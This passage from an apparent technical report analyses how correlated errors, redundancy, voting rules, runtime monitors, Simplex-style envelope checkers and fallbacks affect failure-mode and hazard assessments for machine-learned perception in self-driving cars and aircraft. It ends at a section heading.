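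With $p = 10^{-4}$ and $r = 0.1$, the probability that both fail is about $10^{-5}$, a thousand times the $10^{-8}$ expected if the failures were independent. The table shows the probability for other values of $r$ at the same $p$.

| Correlation $r$ | Both channels fail | Other channel fails, given that one has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.01 |
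| 0.1 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.5 |

The last column is the factor that multiplies $\beta$ in a worksheet row to account for the other channel. It equals $p + r(1-p)$, which is nearly $r$ when failures are rare. With a correlation of 0.1, redundancy therefore lowers $\beta$ by at most a factor of ten, however reliable each channel is.

In Weast's example, a correlation of 0.1 means a joint failure every 100,000 hours, only twice the human interval. The product of two times between failures is not strictly a time, but this matters less than the correlation. If the failures were independent and lasted one second each, they would coincide only about once in $1.8 \times 10^{11}$ hours, so Weast's product would be a cautious estimate. But a shared cause makes both channels fail at the same moment, and shorter failures do not reduce that part of the risk.

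The saving in test data also depends on the correlation. In terms of $r$, the constant in the Mobileye argument is

$$c = 1 + \frac{r(1-p)}{p},$$

so for a fixed correlation it grows as the channels get better. With $r = 0.1$, the limit $6cp^2$ is close to $0.6p$. To meet the target of $10^{-9}$, each subsystem could then make each type of error only about once in $6 \times 10^8$ hours, and testing it would take nearly as much data as testing the whole car.

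Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…?*, make a similar calculation from German accident statistics. In their most favourable case, showing directly that a perception system is safe enough takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million. With a correlation of only 0.01, the requirement rises to 37 billion. They remark that correlations this low are rare in nature.

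Engineers cannot easily avoid the problem by testing for independence. Suppose they examine $10^5$ examples and each channel errs ten times, never on the same example. They can then be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a joint failure is below $3 \times 10^{-5}$, but the correlation between the channels' errors could still be as high as 0.3. To show that joint failures happen at most once in $10^8$ examples, they would need about $3 \times 10^8$ examples without one. Gottschalk and colleagues show more generally that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the complete system. Engineers therefore save data only if they can justify independence in some other way, for instance from the physics of the sensors.

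### Correlations between neural networks

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between pairs of small image classifiers. The classifiers either recognised handwritten letters or sorted small colour photographs into ten classes. The two networks in a pair shared or differed in their training images, architecture and method of setting the starting weights. The researchers ran each combination ten times. The last column of the table is calculated from the formula above.

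| Task | Training images | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Shared | 91.2% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
| Letters | Separate | 89.7% | 0.57–0.58 | 6.4% |
| Photographs | Shared | 72.2% | 0.73–0.74 | 23% |
| Photographs | Separate | 66.2% | 0.65–0.66 | 26% |

Different starting weights barely changed the correlation between the two networks' errors, and neither did a different architecture, although the architectures differed by only one layer. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation but also made them less accurate. As a result, both networks failed together about as often as before on letters, and more often on photographs. The rate of joint failures is therefore a better measure for comparing designs than the correlation, which can drop simply because each network makes more errors of its own.

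The same happened when the researchers trained two networks to make different errors by adding a penalty whenever one repeated the other's mistake. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent. An extreme penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average accuracy from 91 to about 72 per cent.

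Correlation also depended on how certain the networks were. It was between 0.23 and 0.45 on the eighth of the images where they were least certain, and close to 1 on those where they were most certain. The most certain groups probably contained very few errors, but the result still suggests that looking for low confidence may miss shared errors.

Different views of the same object helped more. Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional digits, each network from a different angle, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25. All five were wrong on about 3 per cent of the digits, compared with 0.09 per cent if networks with the same accuracies had failed independently. The researchers caution that rotated digits are only a toy version of different sensors, so their results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

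Larger differences in design can also make errors less correlated. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 photographs. Two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, made strongly correlated errors. Their errors were only weakly correlated with those of simpler networks and decision-tree methods. Li and colleagues did not try to make the models accurate, so the weaker models may have made many errors that a good detector would avoid.

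Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested complete object detectors on 2,000 simulated driving scenes, counting both missed objects and false reports as errors. Two detectors from the same family, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, shared errors on 14.5 per cent of the items, while two with different designs, FCOS and SSD, shared errors on 7.1 per cent. If the detectors in each pair err equally often, the correlations between their errors are roughly 0.7 and 0.2, respectively.

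They also compared five different detectors on one camera with one detector on five cameras. All five detectors erred on 4.4 per cent of the items, while the single detector erred on all five cameras for 9.7 per cent. The cameras were at most 1.2 metres apart, so they had much the same view, unlike the nose and wing cameras of the GE runway system.

Errors may also become more correlated across networks as the networks improve, because more of the remaining errors occur on inputs that are hard for every network. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models had more strongly correlated errors. Whether this also holds for detectors is an open question. If it does, correlations measured on today's detectors would underestimate those of better ones.

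### A camera and a lidar on the same objects

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the nuScenes recordings and checked which of them found each of 187,544 annotated objects. Both found 37.8 per cent of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6 per cent, only the lidar detector found 22.4 per cent, and both missed 31.2 per cent. The correlations in the table come from their published shares.

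| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

The two sensors complement each other, especially for small objects. The camera detector alone found 16.8 per cent of traffic cones and 2.9 per cent of trucks. But their misses are far from independent, even at close range. Within 10 metres, the lidar detector missed 28 per cent of the objects that the camera detector missed. In a worksheet row for the camera, this rate would lower $\beta$ by a factor of about 3.6, whereas assuming independence would lower it by a factor of 6.4.

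Distance is one shared cause, since a distant object covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. Occlusion, where something else partly hides the object, is another, because a parked van that blocks a camera's view also blocks the view of a lidar on the same roof. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera detectors and three lidar detectors on nuScenes pedestrians and found that occlusion strongly affected all six.

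These results provide little evidence that the Mobileye assumption holds for errors that happen once in 100,000 hours, because the detectors tested fail far more often. Both detectors miss the same object only about 1.5 times as often as independent ones would, but the camera detector misses 54 per cent of objects, so this ratio, $c$, cannot exceed 1.9 even if every lidar miss is also a camera miss.

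The miss rates are high partly because Cao and colleagues included distant and partly hidden objects and required each detection to overlap the annotated position enough that one slightly out of place could count as a miss. Mobileye defines a perception error much more narrowly, as one that inevitably leads to a crash. Those errors could be less correlated than ordinary misses if good sensors rarely miss a nearby car for the same reason, or more correlated if only a very unusual object can make a good sensor fail for long enough to cause a crash.

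The study does not include radar, the sensor that best supports the physical argument because it needs no light and works well in fog. Possenti and colleagues found comparatively little research on radar faults. Earlier work also rarely considered faults that occur together, which they call synergistic faults. They published software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, at four levels of severity. Engineers could use it to impair the data from several sensors at once and count how often all the detectors fail, but the result would still depend on how often such combinations occur on the road.

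### Decomposition and dependent-failure analysis

ISO 26262 allows credit for redundancy through ASIL decomposition. Engineers split a safety requirement into redundant requirements, each sufficient to achieve the safety goal, and assign them to separate parts of the system. According to No Magic, a maker of engineering software, an ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, one C and one A, or one D and one QM. Engineers put the original level in parentheses after the reduced one, as in B(D), to keep it visible.

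Redundant parts can be assigned a lower ASIL than the original requirement only if they are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, both redundant requirements keep the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). For a goal rated ASIL D, a camera channel and a lidar channel could each be rated ASIL B, but each would need ASIL D if a shared cause could make both fail. The rule sets no maximum correlation, so engineers have to argue that the independence is sufficient.

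Engineers test whether redundant sensors fail independently with a dependent-failure analysis. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* describes this as a way to check whether a single event or cause could violate a safety goal by affecting elements that should be independent. For ordinary electronics, the analyst looks for shared dependencies such as a power supply, clock or processor. If losing one of them would disable both channels, engineers have to separate the channels or control that failure another way.

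This analysis has a large gap for learned models. ISO states that the part of the standard containing both methods does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing has failed. Two detectors with separate computers and power supplies could therefore pass the analysis and still miss the same cyclists. The 2019 paper on decomposition proposes extending dependent-failure analysis to the technological limits of sensors and perception software. The table lists shared causes that the extended analysis would have to cover.

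| Shared cause | How it can defeat both channels | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both networks learned from recordings that lack the same situations | Separate recordings for each channel |
| Labels | The same annotators overlooked or misplaced the same objects | Separate labelling, with checks between the two sets |
| Architecture | Similar networks find the same inputs difficult | Different designs, or a conventional method in one channel |
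| Pretrained network | Both detectors inherit weaknesses from one starting network | Different starting networks |
| Weather and light | One condition impairs both sensors | A sensor that works in that condition, or a lower speed |
| Rare objects | Neither training set contains anything similar | A channel that detects any obstacle without classifying it |

Errors in labels are especially hard to find. If annotators never mark a certain kind of low trailer, both networks may learn to ignore it. If the same annotators label the test recordings, the trailer is unmarked there too, so the test counts no miss for either channel. The measured correlation could then be low even though the channels share a dangerous weakness.

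Werling and colleagues suggest using different kinds of sensors and training the sensors' networks on independent data sets. When engineers can identify a shared cause, they should split the test data by it and estimate the failure probability separately for each condition. The nuScenes table splits the data by one such cause, distance. The correlation falls from 0.40 for all objects to between 0.16 and 0.36 in the bands closer than 50 metres but does not disappear, so other shared causes remain.

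Engineers can account for unidentified causes with a beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each channel's failures affects all channels at once. (This beta is not the effect probability in a worksheet.) When failures are rare, this share is almost the same as $r$. Werling and colleagues point out that the share is hard to estimate because the failures are so rare.

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that checks, while the system is running, whether its redundant subsystems are independent and diverse. Such a check could reveal that two channels now depend on the same component, for instance after an update, but it could reveal that their networks learned from the same faulty labels only if the developers had recorded where the labels came from.

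Decomposition may also bring less benefit than the lower ASIL implies. The guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary with the level, so lowering a detector from D to B changes little about how engineers should train and test it. The reduction matters more for the conventional software and hardware around the network.

### Voting rules

A car with redundant channels also needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. If it brakes when either of two channels reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both channels do, but a ghost in either channel causes braking. If it brakes only when both report one, a ghost causes braking only when it appears in both channels, but a miss by either channel prevents braking. In the next table, each channel has an assumed probability of $10^{-4}$ of missing an obstacle and the same probability of reporting a ghost.

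| The car brakes if an obstacle appears in | Missed obstacle, $r = 0$ | Missed obstacle, $r = 0.1$ | Ghost braking, $r = 0$ | Ghost braking, $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Both of two channels | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| At least two of three channels | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1 to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1 to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |

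With two channels, redundancy reduces one type of error and roughly doubles the other. The majority rule of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduces both, but it needs three channels, and the design that Mobileye now describes has two. If a car with two channels brakes when either one detects an obstacle, redundancy reduces the test data needed to show that misses are rare, but engineers would still have to show directly that each channel rarely produces dangerous ghosts.

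How much this matters depends on how dangerous ghosts are. Weast regards them mainly as a matter of comfort, because unnecessary braking causes no crash if other drivers keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, however, count hard braking at high speed with a car behind as a safety-critical error. Drivers do follow too closely, as Weast also observes, so an analyst should not rate ghost braking as mild by assuming that they always keep a safe distance.

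Nagao and Machida tested three voting rules on their simulated scenes: accepting an object if any detector reported it, if at least half did, or only if all did. They scored the results by mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. With four different detectors, the rules scored 0.588, 0.609 and 0.493 respectively. The best single detector scored 0.588, so even the best rule added little. Adding a fifth, weaker detector lowered all three scores. No voting rule could have corrected the 4.4 per cent of errors that all five detectors shared.

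Requiring sensors to agree is attractive when one of them produces many false detections. *VaLID* (2024) found that lidar detectors were more accurate overall than camera detectors but produced many false detections, and it uses camera detections to check the lidar's. A strict version of this check could miss many real objects. In Cao and colleagues' results on nuScenes, accepting a report from either sensor would find 68.8 per cent of the objects, while requiring both would find only 37.8 per cent. Within 10 metres, where a missed object leaves the least time to brake, the figures are 94.8 and 70.9 per cent.

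## Trials of monitors, safety envelopes and fallback functions

Engineers can use one main perception system and add a simpler component that checks it, instead of having redundant channels vote as equals. A runtime monitor flags outputs that are probably wrong. An envelope checker compares the car's commands with fixed limits and overrides those that break them. A fallback function takes over when the main function is unfit to continue. An analyst would enter all three on the worksheet as compensating provisions, but each changes different rows.

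### Monitors that flag doubtful outputs

A monitor can examine a network's input, its internal activity or its output, or compare the output with another sensor's data. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) combines two checks in a monitor simple enough to run on the modest processors that carmakers can certify for safety. One check divides the surroundings into cells, marks those where the lidar measures an obstacle, and compares them with the reported objects. The other checks whether each object's movement since the previous frame stays within physical limits, such as a maximum acceleration of 7 m/s².

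The monitor was tested by shifting some of the objects in a driving simulator's true object list and counting how many shifts it caught. When an object jumped by more than 0.4 metres in an occasional frame, the movement check caught more than 95 per cent of the errors. Its recall fell as errors became more frequent, because several wrong positions in a row can look like a normal path. It caught none of the errors in which an object stayed displaced by a constant amount. The lidar check caught about 90 per cent of those once the displacement reached 0.7 metres, but only if the object appeared farther away than it was.

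Speed errors followed the same pattern, with the monitor reliably catching brief ones above 2 m/s but lasting ones only above 6 m/s. Buerkle and colleagues consider speed errors of about 3 m/s typically critical. The movement check therefore works better on scattered errors, which a tracker often filters out anyway, than on lasting errors, which are more likely to cause a crash.

On the worksheet, a monitor changes the next-higher effect of a model error from "wrong object list" to "object list marked as unreliable". The end effect stays the same until other software acts on the flag. Buerkle and colleagues tested only detection. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), found that most studies also tested only detection.

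A monitor can also assess the conditions instead of the objects. The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses the weather, time of day and image qualities such as brightness and blur to predict whether a detector will miss something. It learns fuzzy rules, which link conditions resembling an example image to reliable or unreliable detection, so engineers can read the rules to see why it raised an alarm. The paper compares it with four other monitors on recorded images. A miss counts as hazardous if the object was in the region ahead of the car.

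| Monitor | Hazardous misses flagged, per 1,000 images | Hazardous misses not flagged, per 1,000 images | False alarms, per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.5 | 2.3 | 431 |
| Naive Bayes | 2.2 | 3.5 | 391 |
| Decision tree | 1.1 | 3.8 | 396 |
| Neural network | 4.8 | 0.9 | 769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 5.0 | 32 |

The fuzzy monitor flagged none of the hazardous misses, although according to the abstract it increased safety more than the other monitors did. Its advantage was that it raised far fewer false alarms. The neural network flagged most of the hazardous misses, but it also raised false alarms on three images in four, and a car that reacted to them could hardly drive. The test contained only about a dozen hazardous misses, so the fuzzy monitor's true recall could still be as high as roughly 20 per cent.

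Ferreira and colleagues suggest why such results are often poor. Many monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data, but a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and get a familiar one wrong. When researchers judged these monitors by the network's actual errors, they found many false alarms and many missed errors. The survey also cites work in which simulations revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. This is a reason to prefer closed-loop trials, where the car reacts to the alarm.

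### Envelope checkers and the object that is not on the list

Most envelope checkers follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems. It pairs a high-performance controller that is too complex to verify fully with a simple, verifiable one. The complex controller runs the system unless its next command would take the system outside its safety envelope, in which case the simple controller takes over.

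Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, defines such an envelope for cars. Its rule for following another vehicle assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as $a_{max,brake}$. During its response time $\rho$, the rear car may still be accelerating at up to $a_{max,accel}$, and afterwards it brakes at no less than $a_{min,brake}$. If the rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, the smallest safe distance is

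$$d_{min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{max,accel}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{max,accel})^2}{2a_{min,brake}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{max,brake}}\right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. When the gap falls below $d_{min}$, the rear car must respond within $\rho$ and then brake until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car does not brake harder than assumed or reverse.

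The parameter values are left to regulators. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car ($a_{max,brake}$), two cars travelling at 50 km/h need a gap of 22.9 metres. If the front car has stopped, the gap must be 34.9 metres. A regulator who set $a_{max,brake}$ extremely high would require almost 34.9 metres even when both cars are moving, which would be safer but would obstruct traffic.

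In the worksheet row "planner commands an unsafe speed", this checker can bring $\beta$ for a rear-end collision close to zero, whatever speed the planner commands, as long as the distances and speeds the checker receives are right. It does not help in the row "detector misses a car" if it reads the same object list as the planner. When the stopped car is missing from the list, the checker has no gap to compare with $d_{min}$ and does not intervene. Wrong values in the list are a milder form of the problem. If the front car is travelling at 28 km/h but the list gives 50 km/h, the calculated $d_{min}$ is 8 metres too short.

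In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) make the same criticism of Simplex designs for control and planning. They address it by giving the checker its own obstacle detector, which uses a geometric algorithm without machine learning to separate lidar points on the road from points on obstacles. The detector does not identify what an obstacle is. The car brakes if the detector finds an obstacle in its path that the main system has not reported.

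Because the algorithm is simple, the researchers could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for guaranteed detection at each distance. If $D$ is the distance available for stopping, $a$ the braking and $L$ the computing delay, the highest speed at which the car can always stop is

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL.$$

For obstacles at least 0.75 metres tall, braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the calculated speed limit is 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. With the 0.3-second reaction time that Kaul and colleagues used, the limit would be 56 km/h.

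Researchers tested the design in 2,400 simulated approaches to a stationary vehicle, including a set in which they deleted the vehicle from the main system's output. In that set, outcomes below the speed limit matched those of a car that braked from the first moment, but there were more collisions above the limit. On real recordings in clear weather, the checker's detector missed none of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, although the researchers had to clear 163 apparent misses by hand. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it assumes that the lidar works.

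*Synergistic Simplex* describes a later closed-loop trial in which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road to imitate a missed obstacle. The car hit an obstacle in its lane in all ten runs without the checker and in none with it. But when the obstacle was just outside the lane, the checker stopped the car so often that it completed only one route in ten. The researchers then let the checker use the learned model's lane boundaries, so that it did no more than release the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane, and the car completed seven routes in ten.

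This improvement makes the checker depend on a learned output, which safety standards normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues prove that the checker must not use anything that also feeds the detector it monitors, because a single fault there could make both fail. Lane detection meets this condition because neither output is calculated from the other. But both outputs come from the same model and sensor data, so glare could corrupt them at the same time. A stopped car might then be missing from the object list while the checker wrongly places it in the next lane.

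The researchers place this double fault outside their guarantee, but they calculate its effect. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane fault causes a failure by itself, $f_2$ the same for a missed obstacle, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane fault also misleads the checker. If both faults are present, the failure probability rises from $f_1$ with the original checker to

$$f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3.$$

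With invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, it rises from 0.10 to 0.33. An analyst can accept this only if measurements show that double faults are rare.

### Fallbacks and the authority to act

A fallback changes the row for missing or flagged data. For example, if the GE aircraft could still steer to a stop without its cameras, the end effect listed in its row for lost data would be milder.

Ferreira and colleagues describe the usual fallbacks and their dangers. Handing control to a driver is hazardous when there is little time to react, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. A simpler controller would often be better, but it is hard to design one that does not itself need learned perception. The right action also depends on the situation after the failure. In a 2023 accident in San Francisco, a car's pull-over manoeuvre worsened a pedestrian's injuries.

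Stopping works best where a stationary vehicle is safe. The survey describes a trial with a taxiing aircraft that combined four monitors with emergency braking. Together they prevented every runway departure that the network would have caused in the test set. A car can sometimes avoid stopping. Bansal and colleagues also tested a version in which the checker sends the missed obstacle's position to the planner, which can then choose a new path. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 simulated runs.

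A fallback also needs the authority to override the main system. In one simulated encounter in *AutoAgent0* (2026), an RSS checker requested braking for animals crossing the road. The software that chose between proposed actions scored the original plan higher, so the car drove on, and later braking did not prevent the collisions. The checker's detection did not count as a safeguard because the car did not act on it in time.

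### From recall to credit

The credit for protection depends on its coverage $c$, the share of otherwise harmful errors that the system catches and acts on in time to prevent the end effect. The remaining effect probability is

$$\beta_{rem} = \beta\,(1-c), \qquad c = r\,q\,s,$$

where $r$ is the share of those errors that raise an alarm, $q$ the share of those alarms that come early enough, and $s$ the share of timely alarms after which the response succeeds. An alarm is early enough if detection and reaction both fit within the fault tolerant time interval.

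Suppose one in five dangerous misses would lead to a collision, so $\beta$ is 0.2, and a monitor has a recall of 95 per cent.

| Assumption | Coverage | Remaining $\beta$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm is in time and braking always works | 0.95 | 0.010 | 20 times |
| Half the alarms are too late | 0.475 | 0.105 | 1.9 times |
| Half are too late, and braking works nine times in ten | 0.43 | 0.115 | 1.7 times |

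Because half the alarms come too late, even perfect recall could only halve $\beta$. Engineers would gain more by raising the alarm earlier than by catching the last 5 per cent of errors.

Recall can also mislead when researchers measure it on the wrong errors. Suppose 95 per cent of errors are brief and harmless, and the monitor catches 98 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent persist and cause all the collisions, but the monitor catches only 40 per cent of those. Its overall recall is still 95 per cent, while its coverage is at most 0.40. The movement check of Buerkle and colleagues has this weakness.

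*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small vehicle driving through crossing traffic. The vehicle's planner calculates how much each obstacle constrains its choices, and one monitor raises an alarm when the total becomes unusually high. A second monitor combines fifteen measures of distance, closing speed and required braking. The 2,000 test scenarios included 309 collisions that braking could have prevented. At least one monitor raised an alarm in all 309, but in 78 of them no alarm came early enough to brake in time. In those 78, the earliest alarm was typically only 0.05 seconds too late.

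Counting every alarm would give a recall of 100 per cent, but only 75 per cent of the collisions had a timely alarm. The researchers repeated 85 of the scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the vehicle avoided 82 of the collisions. If braking works equally well after the other timely alarms, coverage is about 0.72. The researchers tuned each monitor separately to allow alarms in up to 10 per cent of harmless scenarios, so using both could exceed that limit. Both monitors need the obstacle's position, so neither would help with an obstacle missing from the list.

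*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) avoids that dependence by giving the emergency brake its own lidar. The brake reacts to obstacles in the corridor the car will sweep along its planned path. In simulations of bends and straight roads with an obstacle at the corridor's edge, a simple four-sided detection area found the obstacle in every trial, but the car crashed in 36.1 per cent of them. On tight bends, the obstacle entered the area too late for the car to stop. An area shaped to follow the car's body through the bend prevented every crash.

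A third shape, a narrow strip, had a reported collision rate of 1.03 per cent but missed the obstacle in 57.7 per cent of trials. Without braking, every trial would have ended in a collision, so the reported rate evidently includes only crashes that followed a braking command. The strip's coverage cannot have exceeded 42 per cent.

Pan and colleagues tested the braking decision separately with small objects crossing the car's path. The system commanded braking in 75.8 per cent of the collisions that it could have avoided. This figure counts commands whether or not they prevented a crash. On average, a command left only 0.048 seconds before full braking had to begin, but the simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to start responding. Many of the commands may therefore have reduced the impact speed without preventing the collision.

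The 75.8 per cent also excludes 93,840 collisions that Pan and colleagues class as unavoidable because the object entered the corridor too late. A main detector that watches the pavement might have reported many of those objects earlier, so these collisions would belong in the denominator of a row for that detector's misses. With them included, the emergency brake acted in at most 26,276 of the 128,503 dangerous crossings that count towards its credit, or 20 per cent.

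Researchers can reduce such ambiguity by defining a successful detection more strictly. *EvoEye* (2026) requires several consecutive warnings before the collision, which excludes isolated alarms. An analyst can count the result as coverage only if the warnings also leave enough time to act.

An alarm that comes too late to prevent a collision can still reduce the risk of death. If a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 7.5 m/s² for the last half second before impact, it hits a pedestrian at 36.5 km/h. According to the injury formula in EPSM, this lowers a 75-year-old's chance of death from 24 to 7 per cent. Coverage therefore depends on the end effect in the row. This alarm provides no coverage if the end effect is a collision, but considerable coverage if it is a death.

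### The new rows

Protection also adds failure modes. It may already be broken when a model error occurs, a case the analyst must include under the FMECA rule for backups. It may also act when the model was right, or respond in a way that itself creates a danger.

| Mechanism | New failure mode | Possible end effect | Evidence on frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Flags a correct output | Car slows or hands over control for no reason | Fewer than 5 false alarms per 1,000 in the movement check of Buerkle and colleagues |
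| Envelope checker | Brakes for an object that is no threat | Collision from behind, or a car that cannot continue | Braking in 1.12% of harmless crossings simulated by Pan and colleagues |
| Fallback | Stops or steers where doing so is dangerous | Collision with other traffic | No frequency from these trials |

Even a low false alarm rate can be too high for a system that checks many objects many times a second. If the limit of 5 in 1,000 applied to each object in each frame, 30 objects at 10 frames per second could produce 1.5 false alarms every second. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would delay braking, as the three-frame rule for ghost obstacles did.

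For end effects of the same severity, protection reduces the total risk only if

$$\lambda\,\beta\,c > \lambda_f\,\beta_f,$$

where $\lambda$ is the hourly rate of dangerous model errors, $\lambda_f$ the rate of false interventions and $\beta_f$ the probability that one of these causes harm. Suppose there are $10^{-4}$ dangerous misses an hour, and $\beta$ is 0.2 and $c$ 0.475, as above. The protection then prevents $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$ collisions an hour. If it brakes hard for no reason once in ten hours, and one such event in 10,000 causes a comparable collision, it adds $10^{-5}$ an hour and cancels the benefit.

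Improving the main detector worsens the balance between the collisions a monitor prevents and those it causes. If retraining cuts dangerous misses to a tenth, the same monitor prevents a tenth as many collisions but still causes as many as before. An analyst therefore has to recalculate the monitor's safety credit after every major change to the model, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

### Severity before or after mitigation

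Analysts disagree about whether protection may also lower the severity rating. Under the Department of Defense's worst-case rule, a missed car stays in Category I and the monitor affects only the probability. Under ISO 26262, engineers similarly assess hazards before taking planned safety mechanisms into account.

One reason to rate severity without counting the protection is that the worst consequence can still happen if the protection fails. The unmitigated rating also determines how carefully engineers must develop the protection. If adding a monitor lowered the severity of failing to detect a car from death to an unplanned stop, the lower rating might seem to justify developing the monitor less rigorously. Keeping the original severity also shows anyone who later wants to remove the monitor to save money what could happen without it.

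The *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2019), from the American and German car industries, has a supplement for monitoring and system response. The analyst records the severity of the original effect and of the effect after the system has reacted. The lower severity may set the priority for further action only if the monitoring has the best possible rating. That rating requires the system to detect the failure and reach a safe state in time, with coverage well above 99.9 per cent. Otherwise, the original severity applies.

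The argument for this approach is that people in the car will normally experience the mitigated effect. If a failed sensor almost always leads to a controlled stop, a worksheet that shows only "collision" does not distinguish a protected design from an unprotected one. Rows with the highest severity would also stay near the top of the list however much engineers improved the monitoring, and might draw attention away from unprotected hazards.

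For learned perception, the evidence usually supports keeping the original severity. Showing 99.9 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 independent errors that would otherwise cause harm, all caught and mitigated in time. Chahine and colleagues had 309 preventable collisions, and alarms were timely for three-quarters of them. The case for a lower severity is strongest for a narrow row such as "stationary obstacle missed below 64 km/h", for which *Perception Simplex* offers a proof as well as simulations. Even there, the analyst would have to include lidar failures, which the proof excludes.

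The worksheet can show the benefit of protection without lowering the severity of a collision. In the example with a $\beta$ of 0.2 and a coverage of 0.475, the analyst can list a collision with probability 0.105, an emergency stop with 0.095 and no effect with 0.8. The collision stays in Category I, and the emergency stop gets its own, usually lower, category. An analyst who also lowered the severity of the collision would count the monitor's benefit twice.

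## Aviation hazard assessments and assurance levels for learned functions

Aviation's functional hazard assessment starts from the functions the aircraft must perform, so engineers rate the severity of failures before they design any monitor or backup. SAE International describes the method in its guideline ARP4761A (2023). A companion guideline, ARP4754B (2023), covers the development process, whose rigour depends on the severity rating. Regulators are now deciding how far this scheme can be applied to learned components.

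### Functions, failure conditions and flight phases

The assessment team first lists the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down on the ground. For each function, the team asks what happens if it stops and what happens if it goes wrong without the crew noticing. The answers depend on the phase of flight. Brakes that come on by themselves are a nuisance while the aircraft taxis slowly, but can be catastrophic late in the take-off run. The team calls each harmful combination of failure and flight phase a failure condition, and classifies it by its worst credible effect on the aircraft, crew and passengers.

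*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* separates loss of its runway-sign warning from malfunction, and divides malfunction into unnecessary warnings and missing ones. An earlier assessment of the same system treated a missing warning as a loss, but the system can be switched on and appear to be working when it misses a sign. The distinction matters for a learned detector because missed signs are among its ordinary errors and the system does not indicate a fault when they occur.

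The same detector can receive very different ratings depending on its use. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three uses for a runway sign detector. If it only displays signs to pilots who are already looking out of the window, the paper assigns development assurance level (DAL) D. If it triggers a warning or automatic braking when the aircraft is about to cross a holding line without permission, the level is C. If it helps to steer an aircraft that taxis by itself, the level is B or A, depending on the category of aircraft. A lower rating therefore depends on the intended use, and it no longer applies once an airline uses the detector for more than that.

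### From severity to an assurance level

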